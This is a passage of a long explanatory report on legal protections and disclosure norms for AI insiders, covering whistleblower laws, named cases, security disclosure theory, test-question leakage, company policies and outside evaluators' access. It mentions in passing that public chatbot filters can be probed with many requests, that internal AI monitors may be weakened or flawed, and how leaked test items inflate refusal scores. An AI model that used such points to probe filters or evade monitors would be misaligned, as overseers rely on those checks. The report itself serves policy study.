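She is then not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret, as long as she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was *necessary* to reveal the breach. This condition limits how much detail she can disclose with protection. For example, a tester hardly needs to publish the questions from a required biology test to reveal that a company skipped it.

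The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. It lets people report in any official EU language, stay anonymous and answer follow-up questions. Gitau and colleagues, two of whom advised on the project, call it the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI. Until August 2, 2026, the directive protected people who used the tool only if their report also concerned another area of EU law, such as product safety or data protection.

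A researcher in San Francisco could also send the AI Office a report, but the directive may not protect her. It works through the national laws of EU countries, and an American court would probably not apply those laws to a dismissal in California.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives frontier developers duties similar to those in SB 53 but seems to have no whistleblower section. Staff in New York can instead rely on the state's general labour law. That law protects current and former employees, and many contractors, who tell a supervisor or a public body about a violation or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that harm to a single person can be enough to meet the danger standard. New York may therefore protect a worried safety tester better than California does, without a whistleblower law specific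 to AI.

It is less certain whether Illinois's frontier AI measure, SB 315, contains such protections. Either way, the state's general Whistleblower Act has given some protection since January 2025 to employees who report substantial and specific dangers in good faith.

### Kokotajlo and the India trial

None of the American laws would have protected Daniel Kokotajlo for telling the New York Times that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. SB 53 would also have been a poor fit because he had left OpenAI and the chatbot's rudeness did not put 50 people at risk of death or injury. OpenAI may not have counted as a frontier developer in 2022, because outside estimates put the computing used to train GPT-4 at about a fifth of the law's threshold. If a large developer today promised such a review in its framework and then skipped it, any employee could report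 it to the Attorney General.

The federal bill would have covered Kokotajlo as a former employee, but only if he had gone to Congress or an agency and reasonably believed that the trial was illegal or seriously dangerous. The European directive would have covered him only if the trial breached EU law, which a trial confined to India might not do.

The federal bill might not have protected his shares either. It forbids retaliation for a report, but OpenAI threatened his shares because he would not sign a contract, before he had reported anything. Gitau and colleagues propose an amendment that comes closer to covering his case, which would forbid employers to impose any agreement that a person could reasonably understand as restricting protected reports.

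### Saunders in the Senate

William Saunders's testimony is almost exactly the kind of disclosure the federal bill would protect. He was a former employee, he spoke to a committee of Congress, and he described weaknesses that could have let hundreds of engineers steal GPT-4. The bill doesn't require a confidential report, so testifying at an open hearing would not have disqualified him. GPT-4 was no longer the newest model when he testified, but under the bill a system only has to be state of the art at the time of the security lapse.

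California's catastrophic-risk rule would probably not have covered him. He had left the company, and the theft of a model counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model then does one of the three things on the list. State law also protects employees who give information to a public body holding a hearing, but only if the information is about a violation of law. If a company now promised strong protection for its model weights in its framework, an employee could report the same weaknesses as a violation.

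A European engineer could report inadequate security to the AI Office. Testimony at a public US Senate hearing would more likely count as public disclosure, so it would have to meet one of the directive's three conditions.

### Robinson's essay

David Robinson published his argument in a magazine, so the American laws do not protect him for the essay itself. He also had less need of them, because he seems to have disclosed no secrets and OpenAI had dropped its general ban on criticism two years before. The European directive may not help him either, because his claim that gradual release guarantees periodic failures is a criticism of a strategy, not a report of a breach.

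SB 53 could have helped him while he still worked at OpenAI. He oversaw the company's safety reports, so he was probably a covered employee. If he had believed that a report was materially misleading, he could have told the Attorney General. No such allegation appears in the press accounts of his essay.

### The three researchers and outside evaluators

Tomek Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and Mikita Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects disclosures to outside evaluators. Under the European directive, a private conversation with an evaluator normally counts as neither a report to an authority nor a public disclosure. But the directive lets a company appoint an outside body to run its internal reporting channel, so a developer could make METR a protected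 recipient by appointing it.

The researchers' internal warnings might give them a better claim. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models, which OpenAI denies. If a court accepted that he was a covered employee and that his warning concerned a specific danger from a catastrophic risk, he would have to show that the warning contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway for mishandling information. The catastrophic risk requirement looks hardest for him to meet, because a model that is harder to monitor is not necessarily dangerous. Under the federal bill, he would not have to meet the casualty threshold, but he would still need a reasonable belief that OpenAI had failed to respond to a specific danger.

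Outside evaluators have even less protection than the developer's own staff who talk to them. The federal bill would not protect someone who works for METR if OpenAI retaliated against her, because she is not OpenAI's employee or contractor. Gitau and colleagues want to extend the bill to anyone with access to a private AI system under a written agreement.

### How wide should protection be?

One reason to keep protection narrow is that officials have limited capacity to judge reports. LawAI thinks California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services still need specialist expertise. Many weak reports from people with little involvement in the testing could cause officials to miss a good one.

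Companies have a legitimate interest in disciplining staff who mishandle secrets. An employee who expects to lose her job could make a report first to protect herself from dismissal. California already presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected reports, though the employer can rebut this. If the law protected every conversation with an outsider, a company might struggle to dismiss someone who had carelessly passed on a training method.

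These worries weigh most heavily against protecting insiders who go public, because nobody can take back a published method. Gitau and colleagues reply that, without any such protection, insiders must either use official channels that may not work or lose all legal protection by going public. They propose conditions similar to Europe's and would exclude classified information. They also argue that a right to go public could replace some regulation, since companies could innovate more freely if staff could warn the public.

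Federal employees in the United States have had protection for going directly to the public for decades, so calling such protection unprecedented is roughly true only of private companies. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government was removing marshals from overnight flights during a hijacking alert. The government considered this sensitive security information, and it reversed its decision to remove the marshals after the story appeared. The Court held that agency rules alone could not remove his protection, despite the government's argument that such disclosures could endanger lives.

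Letting more people report in confidence is much less risky than protecting publication. If a contractor tells the Attorney General about a skipped test, rivals learn nothing, and the contractor may be the person who was supposed to run the test.

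## When does publishing a method do more good than harm?

The usual answer in computer security is that publishing a weakness helps when defenders learn more from it than attackers do and can act on what they learn. If defenders can't act, publication mostly helps attackers.

Programmers often say that there is "no security through obscurity", while a Second World War slogan warned that "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Swire (2004) asked when each is right. He sorted disclosures by how much they help attackers, which they can do by pointing out something attackers would have missed, and how much they help defenders, which they can do by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them.

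| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: a fact that everyone can already look up | Open source: code that many programmers can inspect and repair |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the position of a minefield | Information sharing: a live threat that other defenders need to hear about |

Information sharing is difficult because the best policy is to tell only the defenders, and secrecy agreements can prevent that. Tech Brew reported that in May 2026 Anthropic loosened its confidentiality terms for the partners using Mythos, a model that finds software flaws, so that they could share their findings more widely. But Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, does not share its reports with third parties by default, because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks and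 slower fixes.

Swire also argued that secrecy works best against an attacker who gets one try. Hackers can easily repeat attacks on a firewall or a popular program, and they learn from each attempt. By this reasoning, keeping a public chatbot's filters secret protects them less than it seems to, because anyone can send the chatbot thousands of requests. Secrecy does more to protect a monitor that watches a developer's own agents inside the company, since outsiders can't probe it. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a blog post on a draft of the article, notes that Swire made a similar exception for surveillance, where he thought secrecy greatly helped the defender.

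The security researcher Dave Aitel (2004) thought Swire had made computer security look too much like physical security. He pointed out that people notice when somebody steals a chair but may not know when somebody has hacked them. An AI company might likewise not notice that its model weights had been stolen. A company that hasn't noticed a theft can't learn from it, so it depends more on somebody telling it about the weakness.

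Whether publishing does more good than harm also depends on who has to make the repair. Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many users, no way to inform only the friendly ones, and no hierarchy that can order them to act. The situation is nearly the opposite when a developer runs its model on its own computers. It can fix a flaw for every user at once, so a private report should be enough if managers act on it. The case for going public is stronger when they don't, or when thousands of people have downloaded the model and run it themselves.

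*A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* distinguishes secrecy for security from secrecy to keep an advantage over rivals. A developer that says it is withholding a method for security may have both motives, and outsiders can't easily tell which was decisive.

### Harms that nobody can patch

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics responded with arguments from software security, saying that attackers could build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile.

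Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, replied that these arguments depend on flaws being easy to patch, which is often not the case with AI. Programmers can usually patch a software flaw within weeks and send the patch out over the internet. But when criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, they exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which nobody can patch and people would not want to lose.

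Software that detects AI output is only a partial defence. Catching a cloned voice would require monitoring telephone calls, and the system would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also train against a detector. Grover's developers found that the fake news articles it generated were harder to catch after being filtered through its detector, unless the detector was retrained on many of the articles that got through.

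Shevlane and Dafoe also asked which attackers benefit from publication. The most capable ones could have discovered the method themselves, and the least capable can't use it. Publication most helps those in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the method but could not have discovered it. Who falls in this zone depends on how much is published. An insight alone helps skilled rivals, working code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help people who could not have paid for the training.

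They rejected the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, because everyone who reasoned that way would publish. They suggested asking which decision one would want the whole field to make. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publication does in computer security.

This is a good argument against publishing a training recipe, but it applies less well to much of what former insiders disclose. A developer can often fix a weak filter or a badly guarded server centrally, as it would fix any other software. Shevlane and Dafoe also counted only the effects on deliberate misuse. They acknowledged that openness helps outsiders hold AI companies to account, but they did not weigh that benefit, which is usually the whole reason somebody reveals that a company skipped a safety test.

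Their contrast with software has also weakened since 2020, because AI models now find flaws faster than people repair them. According to its own dashboard, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws found by its models to 680 open source projects by November 2, 2026. It knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, about one in eight. Some of the reports were only days old, and 3,225 had gone out without an independent check, so they may include false alarms. Even so, a flaw that programmers can patch may remain unpatched for a long time if thousands of reports arrive at once.

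### Coordinated disclosure and its deadlines

Most security researchers balance openness and secrecy by choosing when to publish. In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the system's owner first, and publishes once it is fixed or a deadline passes.

Google Project Zero gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw. If the company does so, the team publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. If there is no fix by day 90, the team publishes anyway, unless the company commits to delivering one within the next 14 days. When attackers are already using a flaw, the deadline is seven days.

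For more than a decade, Google's researchers let companies decide when to publish flaws. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The researchers then set deadlines for publication. Under these deadlines, Google's Project Zero had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws before a patch was available by July 2025, so companies had fixed 95.5% in time. These figures don't prove that deadlines caused the improvement, but Google also reports that one company responded 40% faster over seven years.

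An obvious objection to publishing an unfixed flaw is that it endangers users. Google answers that its reports usually describe only one part of an attack, and that anybody skilled enough to build the rest could find another flaw. That is plausible for a small number of flaws that are difficult to exploit, but it would be a poor defence of publishing one that a beginner could exploit.

Since 2025 the team has taken an earlier step, announcing within about a week of a report which company received it, which product is affected and when the deadline expires. Willis (2025), announcing the trial for the team, called this "an alert, not a blueprint". The announcement is a disclosure at the first level of detail, meant mainly to warn other companies whose products depend on the flawed one.

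AI developers have chosen different rules for disclosing the flaws they find in other people's software. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no strict timetable. OpenAI normally waits for the owner's consent before publishing, but may publish without it if the owner doesn't act diligently. Anthropic has used a 90-day deadline. For reports made from January 1, 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens this to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, with a possible 14-day extension. Attackers may soon find the same flaws with similar tools, which is a reason for shorter deadlines, but these will give overworked maintainers less time for each repair.

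A disclosure deadline creates pressure only if the finder keeps to it. The security firm VulnCheck complained around June 2026 that Anthropic had not disclosed ten findings that were past its 90-day limit.

Anthropic's policy supports outside researchers' right to publish flaws they find in its systems, but the company asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it has confirmed in writing that they may. In its trial, by contrast, Google treats the existence of a flaw as safe to announce within a week.

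These rules are harder to apply to flaws in AI models themselves. A prompt that defeats one model's refusals may also work on a competitor's, so the person who finds it may have several developers to tell. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposed that developers warn one another of significant risks. In May 2026, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, still listed as an open question how long to wait before publishing prompts that work against almost any safeguard.

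A former employee can follow the same steps in the same order, but is in a weaker position than an outside researcher, who usually owes the company nothing. Former employees are often bound by confidentiality agreements that don't expire after 90 days. And if the complaint is that tests are too short, there is no patch to show whether the company has dealt with it. The closest legal equivalent to these steps is the European directive's protection for people who go public after an authority has failed to act.

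### Michael Lynn and the Cisco routers

The best-known case of a researcher who left his job to disclose a flaw is that of Michael Lynn in 2005. Lynn worked for Internet Security Systems (ISS), a security company, and had worked out how an attacker could take control of Cisco routers, which carried much of the internet's traffic. He planned to present his findings at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, and ISS had approved the talk.

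Two days before the conference, ISS withdrew its approval of Lynn's talk at Cisco's urging, according to eWeek's *Lessons to Learn from Cisco vs. Lynn*. Princeton CITP's *ISS Caught in the Middle in Cisco Security Flap* describes how Cisco employees tore his paper out of the printed proceedings. ISS told him to speak about something else. On July 27 he resigned and gave the talk anyway.

Lynn's lawyer, Jennifer Granick, explained his reasons in *An Insider's View of 'Ciscogate'* (2005), a blog post that she called "clearly partisan". According to Granick, Lynn knew that Cisco had already fixed the flaw, but he thought the company had done far too little to persuade customers to install the new version. He also believed that Chinese hackers were working on similar attacks.

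He showed enough to prove that the attack worked but withheld the program that carried it out. On the four-level scale, he disclosed part of the method and none of the material. Granick wrote that Cisco employees who had vetted the information had been unable to build an attack from it. Cisco disagreed about the risk and objected to "code pointers" that could help an attacker. It also said that it and ISS had prepared a safer version of the talk, but that the conference would not let them give it.

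Cisco and ISS sued Lynn and Black Hat the same day. They claimed copyright in the slides and in fragments of Cisco's code, alleged that Lynn had taken trade secrets by reverse-engineering Cisco's software, and accused him of breaching his confidentiality agreement with ISS. Granick doubted that any court would let a company treat a product's flaw as a trade secret. She compared this to a carmaker claiming secrecy for the fact that its car explodes in a collision. She also noted that California law expressly allows reverse engineering.

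No court decided these questions, because the parties settled within 24 hours. Lynn and Black Hat agreed to a permanent injunction against distributing the talk, the video or the code. According to AP's *Cisco, Security Researcher Settle Dispute* (2005), Lynn also had to return any Cisco source code he held, but he could still discuss internet security using lawfully obtained material. Cisco called the disclosure "irresponsible" and the information "illegally obtained" in its *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005). Lynn told reporters that he was obeying the order but did not regret speaking, according to eWeek's *Researcher Defends Decision to Spill Beans on IOS Flaw* (2005).

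On July 29, two days after the talk, Cisco (2005) published a full security notice telling customers which versions to install. It had been shipping repaired versions since April. In its statement on the injunction, the company said it published the notice to clear up confusion caused by Lynn, so the talk evidently affected when customers got the warning.

The delay between the repair and the notice matters because, as Google Project Zero observes, attackers study patches to work out what was wrong. Customers rarely have time to do that, so if a company releases a repair without explaining its importance, attackers may understand it before customers do.

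In *Implications of the Lynn Cisco Research, and Moving Forward*, Jeff Moss (2005), who ran Black Hat, claimed that owners had patched thousands of routers because of the talk. He gave no source for the number and had been a party to the dispute. Schneier (2005) argued in *More Lynn/Cisco Information* that the attempt to suppress the talk made the flaw the biggest story of the conference and gave hackers a motive to finish the attack out of spite. A report carried by LinuxSecurity describes half a dozen researchers in a room trying to finish it.

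FBI agents asked questions about Lynn's talk at the conference, but the civil case ended, and by November he was working for Juniper, Cisco's main rival, according to eWeek's *Cisco IOS Hacker Finds Work at Juniper* (2005).

Publication probably did more good than harm here, mainly because a repair existed and thousands of separate owners had to install it. Those conditions would also hold for a flaw in an AI model that many firms run on their own computers, but not for an unrepaired weakness inside one developer's network, where only the company's own staff can act.

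### When test questions leak

A published test loses value in a different way from a published flaw. Suppose a developer uses 200 harmful requests to test whether its model refuses them. The model truly refuses 70% of such requests, so it should refuse about 140. Then 50 of the items leak, and the developer trains the model, knowingly or not, to refuse all of them. The model still refuses 70% of the other 150, which is 105, and scores 155 out of 200:

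0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 70% = 77.5%

The model looks safer than it is. If the leaked share is *c* and the true refusal rate is *r*, the score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*r*, which is too high by *c*(1 − *r*). The error is therefore larger for models that refuse less. With a 25% leak, a model that truly refuses 70% of requests would score 7.5 points too high, at 77.5%, while one that truly refuses only 30% would score 17.5 points too high, at 47.5%.

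Testers can spot the problem easily if they know which items leaked. If the items are independent, a model that truly refuses 70% of requests would refuse all 50 leaked requests by chance less than once in 50 million tries. Testers who don't know about the leak could mistake a 7.5-point rise for ordinary progress.

Some of the rise may be real progress, because a model trained on the leaked items might also learn to refuse similar requests. Only testing the model on new questions can show whether it did. Contamination can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. If a biology test leaks with its answers, the next model may recite them without understanding the subject, and the developer may delay the model unnecessarily.

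How much models gain from training on published test questions varies widely. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, wrote new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public test. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones, but the leading models' scores barely dropped. The effect was much larger in a 2023 experiment by Shuo Yang and colleagues, who trained a fairly small model on reworded test questions and found that it matched the scores of GPT-4, a far more capable model. The usual check for test questions in training data, which looks for matching strings of words, did not detect the reworded ones. Both studies measured ability, so they are only indirect evidence about tests of whether models refuse harmful requests.

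The standard defence is to publish a few sample questions, keep the rest private and compare a model's scores on the two sets. A much higher score on the public questions suggests that the model has seen them before. Testers can also replace questions regularly, or put a unique string of characters in the test files so that developers can filter them out of training data. The string works only if developers look for it and nobody has copied the questions without it.

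Outsiders can't judge the quality of private test questions, so a developer could keep an easy test secret and report an excellent score.

### Which details are worth the risk

The four levels of detail carry different risks for each kind of inside knowledge. The table gives a rough judgement.

| Kind of knowledge | What the public can use at low risk | What adds most of the danger | Can anyone undo the harm? |
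|---|---|---|---|
| Model design and training | That a design makes a model harder to monitor, though this can also help rivals | The training recipe | No |
| Evaluation procedures | That a company skipped a test, or the overall result | The questions and answers | Yes, by writing new ones |
| Safeguards | That a safeguard often fails | How to get past it | Usually, unless people have downloaded the model |
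| Company security | What a weakness exposed, once the company has fixed it | Where an open weakness is and how to use it | Only before a theft |
| Unreleased capability results | That a model crossed a danger threshold | How testers got the model to do it | No, though others may soon reach the same result |

Disclosing plain facts about evaluations gives the public the most benefit for the least risk. If a former employee reveals that a company released a specific model without running the biology test on it, customers, investors and regulators can demand an explanation, while an attacker learns only that the test wasn't run.

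Explaining how a test works is a closer call, but publishing the procedure and holding back the questions gets most of the benefit.

Model design is the hardest case. Disclosing just the basic fact about Astra's design was enough to warn the public, but it may also have encouraged rivals to use recurrent depth. For security weaknesses, timing can matter more than detail. William Saunders's testimony was safer because it described past weaknesses rather than ones that were still unfixed.

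### Checking a claim without publishing the method

Vague claims are safe to publish partly because people can't do much with them, but that also makes them hard to check. For example, "testing was rushed" could describe a reckless launch or an ordinary busy month.

A disclosure is more likely to do more good than harm if it describes conduct exactly but leaves the technique vague. Daniel Kokotajlo's account of the India trial did this, and it was specific enough for Microsoft to deny and then confirm. But dates and names can identify an anonymous source, and a confidentiality agreement may well cover such details.

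A former insider can also show the evidence to a reviewer who will keep it secret and report only a conclusion. Anthropic does something similar with the software flaws its models find. By November 2026, six outside security firms had examined 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Readers learn roughly how reliable the findings are without seeing any unpatched flaws. However, Anthropic chose the firms, and a firm can check a software flaw by reproducing it. To check a claim that a developer cut a test short, a reviewer would instead need documents or witnesses.

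Each possible reviewer has a weakness. An outside evaluator may need the developer's permission to publish, a regulator may have few specialists, and a lawyer usually can't judge how dangerous a model is.

Anthropic publishes a hash of the details of each flaw before it reveals them, so that readers can later check that the details have not changed. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody can practically work back from the string to the text.

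A tester could do the same with a written account of a skipped test. She would publish a hash of the account, leave the text with her lawyer, and release it only if the company denied the facts. The hash would show that she had not invented the details afterwards, but not that they were true. Publishing it would also warn the company that she had something to release. If her account were short and predictable, somebody could work out the text by hashing likely guesses, so she would need to add random characters before hashing it.

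Many insiders need advice before they need proof, because they can't tell whether what they have seen is dangerous or normal. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, has offered a service called Third Opinion, which helps a worried employee write a question that leaves out confidential details, takes it to independent experts and passes back their answers. The tester might ask what a biology test would miss if a company ran it only on a version of a model that refuses dangerous requests. She wouldn't have to name the company, the model or the test.

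The experts can tell her how serious her concern would be if she has the facts right, but not whether she does. Because few companies train frontier models, an unusual question may reveal which one she works for.

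## Which practices have changed because of disclosures?

OpenAI dropped its general ban on criticism by former staff within days of Vox's article in May 2024. Few later changes are as easy to trace to a disclosure, because companies rarely explain why they change a practice and often have several reasons.

A disclosure can reasonably count as the cause of a change if four conditions hold:

1. The change came after the disclosure.
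2. The developer or official who made the change gave the disclosure as a reason.
3. No other cause explains the change better.
4. The change lasted.

The second condition is strict. A company may not want to credit a critic, because that could encourage other critics or help someone who is suing it. Grading the link between a disclosure and a change is therefore more useful than accepting or rejecting it. The link is *stated* if the people responsible for the change gave the disclosure as a reason. It is *plausible* if the change came after the disclosure and fits it, but those people did not cite the disclosure or another cause fits about as well. It is *unsupported* if the change began before the disclosure or another cause fits better.

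| Change | Disclosure that might explain it | Link | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ends its general ban on criticism, May 2024 | Vox's publication of the exit documents | Stated, since Sam Altman apologised for a provision that Vox had revealed | Yes, so far |
| Senator Grassley asks OpenAI for its employment agreements, August 2024 | Staff complaints about rushed tests and restrictive contracts | Stated | He later wrote a bill |
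| OpenAI publishes its policy for raising concerns, October 2024 | The exit documents and the complaints that followed | Plausible | Yes |
| Anthropic publishes a policy, December 2025 | None in particular | Unsupported | Yes |
| OpenAI monitors its test environments more closely, summer 2026 | Two employees' e-mails to executives | Unsupported, since OpenAI named the Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities | Too early to tell |
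| OpenAI searches for a leaker, September 2026 | The Astra leak | Stated | Unclear |
| Evaluators get more access and freedom to publish, autumn 2026 | Jacob Coxon's resignation posts | Plausible | Too early to tell |
| Anthropic keeps model architecture from METR, October 2026 | The Astra leak | Plausible | Too early to tell |

### Policies for raising concerns

OpenAI published its whistleblower policy in October 2024. The policy already existed that August, when OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois cited it in response to a senator's letter, according to *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), a Washington Post story in the Press Herald. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, 2025) wrote that OpenAI published the policy "following revelations" about its non-disparagement clauses. This is probably right, but the explanation suited AIWI's campaign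 for other companies to publish their policies before they had scandals of their own. On the page that introduces the policy, OpenAI (2026) gives only a general reason, that rigorous debate is essential to making AI safe.

The same page dates OpenAI's anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, to April 2024. That was before Vox's article and before the June "Right to Warn" letter, which asked for an anonymous channel. No public disclosure prompted the hotline, though private complaints inside the company may have.

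The policy version that OpenAI (2026) adopted on January 12 forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. Staff may go to a regulator or to Congress without telling OpenAI first. Its examples of safety concerns include gaps in red-teaming and failures to follow the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and normally to give an update within 30 days.

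OpenAI handles safety concerns through a different process, which the policy says is not a formal investigation. Its compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision in question with enough information, and can pass the concern to the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. An employee who reports that a biology test was too short might therefore learn only that the right executives decided to shorten it.

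OpenAI's policy offers less to former insiders than to current ones. Its general section covers employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services to the company. Former employees are mentioned only in an appendix on the European Union. Only that appendix describes when someone may safely go to the press. Elsewhere the policy lists "media leaks" as misconduct that colleagues should report. According to the introductory page, current and former staff still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

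The policy is also relevant to the dismissals of October 2026. It lists using unapproved communication channels as misconduct, which supports OpenAI's claim that it had a rule about this. But it does not explain how staff should talk to an evaluator OpenAI has invited in, and Tomek Korbak says those rules were still being worked out. Staff can report misconduct to Global Security Investigations, among other teams. According to Hindustan Times, that team questioned Korbak and his two colleagues about the leak, so an employee who is unsure whether she has broken a secrecy rule would probably report misconduct elsewhere.

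In December 2025 Transformer objected that OpenAI's other reporting channels ran through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. The January text puts the compliance team in charge of the Integrity Line, but the legal and security teams still handle some reports.

### What other developers have published

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reported that Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy but planned to share more soon. Anthropic published one the next month. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for severe risks. Staff can report anonymously to the executive responsible for the framework, or to Anthropic's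 president if the report concerns that executive.

AIWI called Anthropic the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. It is right about the scandal, since the Future of Life Institute knew of no recent whistleblower case at Anthropic. Its claim about regulators is less convincing. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to have an anonymous channel, took effect two weeks after Anthropic published. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also notes that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers gives publishing such a policy as an example of a healthy risk culture. These rules explain Anthropic's decision better than any disclosure does, though AIWI's campaign may have helped.

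Law and competition also explain why OpenAI revised its policy in January. The new policy names California's law, and The Information reported that the revision followed similar steps by Anthropic.

By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were still the only two of the nine companies in the index that had published a dedicated whistleblowing policy. Google describes its reporting channels in a code of conduct, and Meta shares its policy only with the people it covers. Meta also told the institute it was writing a procedure for reporting AI risks. xAI and Mistral, a French developer, say they protect whistleblowers but have not published their rules.

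The institute also scored the quality of each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, while the other five companies averaged 1.0 or less. Google and Meta did well partly because the institute counted their answers to its survey. At least one score looks wrong. OpenAI got zero on whether investigators and anonymous reporters can communicate, although its policy says they can do so through the Integrity Line.

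A good policy also gives critics little protection if the company punishes them in other ways. The institute criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy who wrote a memoir about the company. Meta says she broke the agreement. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

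The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) began its campaign in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company staff. AIWI's *AI Companies* asked developers to publish their complete whistleblowing policies, including who is protected and how investigations work. In the following eleven months, Anthropic was the only company to join OpenAI in doing so. One company, which The Information does not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. The Information also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. However, Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53.

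The index may have had some influence. Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, told Fortune (2025) that companies had begun to take it more seriously, and cited Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an example of progress. But he was assessing the effect of his own organisation's work, and Google still had no dedicated public policy six months later.

AIWI also wants companies to publish evidence that their channels work. According to SEC figures it cites, people had first reported internally in 75% of successful cases and 95% of documented retaliation cases. Employers can't easily retaliate over reports they don't know about, which makes the second figure less alarming, but it still helps explain why employees may want more than a written promise. Anthropic has promised to monitor its system, with internal and external reviews, but the institute gave all nine companies zero for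 measuring how well their systems work.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, outside evaluators gained more freedom to publish, which gives insiders more reason to confide in them.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. In a pilot from July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher working inside OpenAI. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (Reuters, in The Straits Times) reports that both researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI had the researchers accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the premises.

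OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot. The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and they could not independently disclose the redactions. METR has since said that OpenAI redacted some findings, but readers can't judge how important those findings are.

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on October 15, gives METR more freedom, since Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the findings. The day before, METR had proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff, according to Reuters. These would help employees who do not want to criticise a decision in front of the manager who made it.

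Anthropic gives other evaluators weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, still needs approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after that review.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, the evaluators can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot request them merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, which the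 evaluators in the summer pilot could not do on their own authority.

### Did Coxon's resignation open the door?

On September 12, days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR story, describes the pledge as a response to safety concerns and reports that Coxon's warning had caught lawmakers' attention. Given the timing and the public reaction, it is plausible that Coxon's resignation hastened the pledge.

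But the attack on Hugging Face is at least as good an explanation. Coxon himself was reacting to it, and told the Wall Street Journal that METR's report on it had shocked him. If he had stayed silent, both companies would still have had to explain how they would prevent another attack.

His resignation also cannot explain some of the access, which began too early. METR (2025) had already commented publicly on Anthropic's redactions in a report of October 2025, and found them justified on balance. According to METR's list of publications, one of its staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring for a report in March 2026. OpenAI's pilot ended weeks before Coxon spoke.

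OpenAI has given a different reason for the November agreements. According to Mowshowitz, the company said that they fulfilled its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. He welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. The dismissed researchers' letter of October 8, which urged OpenAI to keep the promise, may have made the promise harder to abandon. However, OpenAI said at once that it remained committed to outside evaluators, so the letter may have changed nothing.

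The companies also still choose their evaluators, so an evaluator that publishes unwelcome findings risks not being invited back, even if the company can't veto the report.

### Tighter secrecy

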